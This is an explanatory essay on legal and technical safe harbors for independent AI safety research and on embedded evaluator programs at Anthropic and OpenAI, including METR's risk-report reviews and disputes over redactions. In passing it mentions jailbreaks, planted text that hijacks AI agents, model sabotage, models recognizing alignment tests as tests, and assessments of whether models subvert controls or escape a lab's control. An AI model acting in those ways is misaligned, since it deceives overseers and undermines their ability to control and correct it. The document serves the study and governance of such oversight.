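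Neither commitment can protect a researcher from prosecution, because a company can give up only its own claims. Some violations of both laws are crimes, and in some jurisdictions it can be illegal to knowingly generate certain images for any reason. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, Ilona Cohen says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting flaws.

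### Whether bad actors could hide behind it

The main objection is that someone who wanted instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer would judge afterwards. A person who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose the protection, and companies would still have to prevent misuse.

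Judging people by what they do with their results works well for lawsuits, because a suit comes after there is evidence of what they did, and the threat of one probably deters few criminals anyway. It works less well for account suspensions. A lab that sees a stranger extracting instructions for making a pathogen has to decide quickly whether to cut them off, long before anyone can know whether they will report the flaw. The technical safe harbor therefore relies on registration and affiliation, so its protection depends partly on who the researcher is.

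That seems a reasonable trade-off for research on the most dangerous topics. It is harder to justify for a test of political bias, where a lab could leave the account open during a review with very little risk. Longpre and colleagues concede that these trade-offs need more empirical study and that counterarguments to their proposal need fuller discussion.

### Programs where the lab chooses

A lab can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the testers itself. Some labs invite outsiders to test models before release, or run programs that give researchers deeper access or free credits. Longpre and colleagues welcome these programs but don't consider them a substitute for independent testing. Applicants often didn't hear back, even when the lab had rejected them, and there was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

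OpenAI's network of outside testers works in a similar way. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vets the applicants, commissions the tests and decides who carries them out, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. An invited tester may see more of a model than a customer can, but a lab is unlikely to commission a study that could be used against it in court, such as Southen's research on plagiarism.

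### The labs' response and the copyright petition

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbor in January 2024 to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, although they found its scope ambiguous. They also emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no answer. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) still described AI companies as implicitly threatening to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

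Supporters also asked the government for protection. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 for research on bias in generative AI. Others, such as HackerOne and a group of academics including Klyman, asked for it to cover research on other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended denying the exemption, and the final rule denied it.

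The denial is less of a setback for researchers than it sounds, because the Register found that their work probably doesn't fall under section 1201. Academics had said that a suspended researcher might open a new account with a different credit card and phone number, but most district courts have held that using valid login details, even without authorization, isn't circumvention. Spacing out queries to stay under a rate limit is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office says in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

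The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Hacking Policy Council, which had backed the exemption, was pleased with this clarification. But the clarification doesn't guarantee protection, because a court could read the law differently. The Register also called the record thin and said she wasn't approving the conduct.

The Register of Copyrights concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service and their control of accounts, which a copyright exemption couldn't change. In support, she quoted Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal safe harbors don't prevent account suspensions. She suggested that Congress might wish to act. If she is right, the technical safe harbor matters more than the legal one, and researchers will have to get it from the labs or from new legislation.

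### Policies in 2026

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of some safety problems, such as text planted by an attacker that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on cataloging security vulnerabilities and encourages people to report safety issues through dedicated channels. A test doesn't break the rules just because it is ineligible for a reward, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak can't cite the bounty as permission.

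Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop reports it, defines good-faith research as testing information systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove the flaw exists and must not disclose it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. The definition probably doesn't cover a researcher studying whether Claude flatters its users, because flattery isn't obviously a vulnerability in an information system.

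Since January, HackerOne's customers have been able to adopt a ready-made safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for any "unintended outcome", which seems to include bias and jailbreaks. A company that adopts it waives conflicting terms on a limited basis and promises not to sue researchers or report them, even for bypassing technical protections. This is close to the legal commitment that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it contains no explicit promise to keep accounts open. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer in its announcement, but not as a company that has adopted the safe harbor.

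The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the EU's code as voluntary, so it binds only the labs that sign it. Those labs promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, whether through legal action or technical measures such as restricting their accounts. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse sensitive user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the lab's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

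The Code thus combines legal and technical protection and specifies what would forfeit it. But the promise is part of a measure on monitoring models after release, and it covers evaluators who get free access from a lab for that purpose. Labs publish the selection criteria and assess the applications. A researcher who never applied or was rejected probably can't rely on the promise, so a lab could comply with the Code and still close the account of someone who tested its model without asking.

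## What happened when labs let evaluators in

METR, unlike researchers who test with an ordinary account, has had access to some of Anthropic's private evidence since 2025, when it first reviewed one of the company's risk reports. In a risk report, a lab makes its case for how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice. Anthropic gave METR both private and public versions, so METR could compare them.

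### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The 2025 report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that this risk was low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The evaluators had read a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Their main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal, though they thought this unlikely.

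In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It worried that the model might recognize Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make good results less reassuring, and it knew of some mild misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR also acknowledged that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and not only on Anthropic's argument.

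In May, METR was harsher about Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had cited a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field suggested that the model couldn't do so.

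Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the models it had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

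The public wording wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the wording left out uncertainty where it mattered most. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Querying Claude would not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

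In early 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents working inside a lab could escape its control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the cases it notes, no company redacted anything important to its conclusions.

### The September pledges and the open letter

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access to some or all of the systems its staff use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to do the same, with employee-level access. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

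On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published the open letter on how this should work. It sets five minimum conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. A lab may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. **Several viewpoints.** A lab embeds more than one organization and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
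3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak directly to the lab's board and publish their findings and evidence. The lab has a limited time to make redactions, and may make them only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators can reach unflattering conclusions without facing a lawsuit or losing their funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the lab's own senior risk assessors see and can talk to staff one-on-one.

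The letter offers AEF-1, a standard the Forum published in December 2025, as an example of how to codify such terms. The Forum has an interest in the outcome because its members do this kind of work. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. Transluce later got one of OpenAI's assessments.

### What the labs agreed to

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
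| Independence | METR took no payment for its November assessment; Anthropic pays Accenture | Rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods |
| Several viewpoints | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Transparency | No veto over METR's conclusions, but a right to redact | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
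| Protection and funding | No settled funding system | A process for resolving disputes |
| Access | Employee-like, for six METR staff | Some internal resources, depending on the assessment |

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR evaluators employee-like access. They received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic kept a contractual right to redact information from the reports they publish.

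Anthropic's choice of Accenture is harder to reconcile with the letter. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic cites Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI and says each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits if its clients trust the models it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), it is paying Accenture even though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The letter rules out such payments only if they depend on the findings, but an evaluator that expects years of fees has a reason to stay on good terms with its client.

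METR avoids direct payment from labs but accepts free tokens (model usage that would otherwise cost money). It took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment but did receive free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says on its website that several labs have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

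OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each one is narrower than an employee's access:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and sets its own priorities within that run. It has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
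- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. It will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the evaluators credible, but says the agreements fall short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which he finds plausible, but didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He seems right about the gap, since OpenAI says the access covers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use.

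On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo could say this publicly because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of the pilot.

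OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Under a stricter rule for staff interviews, Apollo can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or misquoted remarks, but it also lets the company keep an employee's account of a problem out of the report if the problem left no other trace.

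OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR. The allegation doesn't establish that they did anything wrong, but their dismissal could give colleagues another reason to be guarded, even in interviews that OpenAI has approved.

### METR's November assessment

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The assessment wasn't a full trial of employee-like access, which Anthropic announced only in October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

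METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

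The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speedup is less secure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute that researchers use to test ideas. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

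software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling research labor alone speeds up progress by only about 46%, while doubling both labor and compute doubles it. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for that extra compute brings AI's share of the speedup below 50%. Outsiders will struggle to settle the question because Anthropic treats information about its compute as commercially sensitive.

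### What the redactions mean

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

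Anthropic's stated reason is plausible. Evidence of how a lab speeds up its research would help competitors do the same, and faster competitors could make the whole field more dangerous. The redactions in 2025 were small, and METR found them justified. They covered details of training and data filtering, whereas the November assessment was about the pace of research. If that explains the difference, the public will probably see the least evidence about the pace of research, where it needs evidence most.

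METR published an alarming verdict, so the redactions don't seem to have hidden an embarrassing one. But they make readers rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty, which Cotra's proposal for publishing evidence was meant to avoid. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read it differently.

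A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but refuses to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the idea in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He would have liked fewer redactions but prefers the redacted report to none.

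Outsiders could use even the redacted version to challenge a lab's own account. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

### Whether METR is a real check

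SE Gyges's post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic meaningfully. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR has no legal powers and works inside Anthropic only with the company's consent. The objection about staff is also somewhat persuasive, because two and a half people can't examine much of a large company in 11 weeks.

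*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through donors and people who move between organizations. Page Hedley, for example, runs the Forum member Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in the AEF-1 standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. No standard can remove an evaluator's worry that it will lose future access if its report is harsh.

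METR's record is the best reply to the worry that evaluators will go easy on labs to keep their access. In May it told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it challenged the company's claim about its own threshold. An evaluator mainly concerned with keeping its access would probably have done neither. But in all four reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The models may really have been low-risk, or METR may have been reluctant to reach a conclusion that would lose it access. Four reviews of one company aren't enough to tell which.

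Audits could also give labs credibility they haven't earned. The May review, for example, found the lab's case inadequate, but "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would still have been an accurate headline for it. Anthropic says embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it. That is true only if people read more than the verdict, and parts of the review are redacted.

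### Whether findings change decisions

The clearest known effect of METR's reviews is on Anthropic's own reports. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. At METR's request, Anthropic also added details about how it had compared its models. METR expected similar corrections after its reviews in March and May.

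There is no well-documented case of a lab delaying a release or stopping a training run because of an embedded evaluator's finding. The timing of the reviews made this unlikely, because Opus 4.6 was already in public use when METR reviewed the sabotage report, and METR's verdict on the July models came out in November. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an outside review of the August report but hadn't, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

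OpenAI's pilots could produce findings early enough to matter, because Apollo and METR can examine snapshots of models taken partway through training. Goodfire's work is the most likely to change a model directly, since OpenAI's researchers plan to use it to improve safety. But it is the least like an audit, because it is mainly for the lab.
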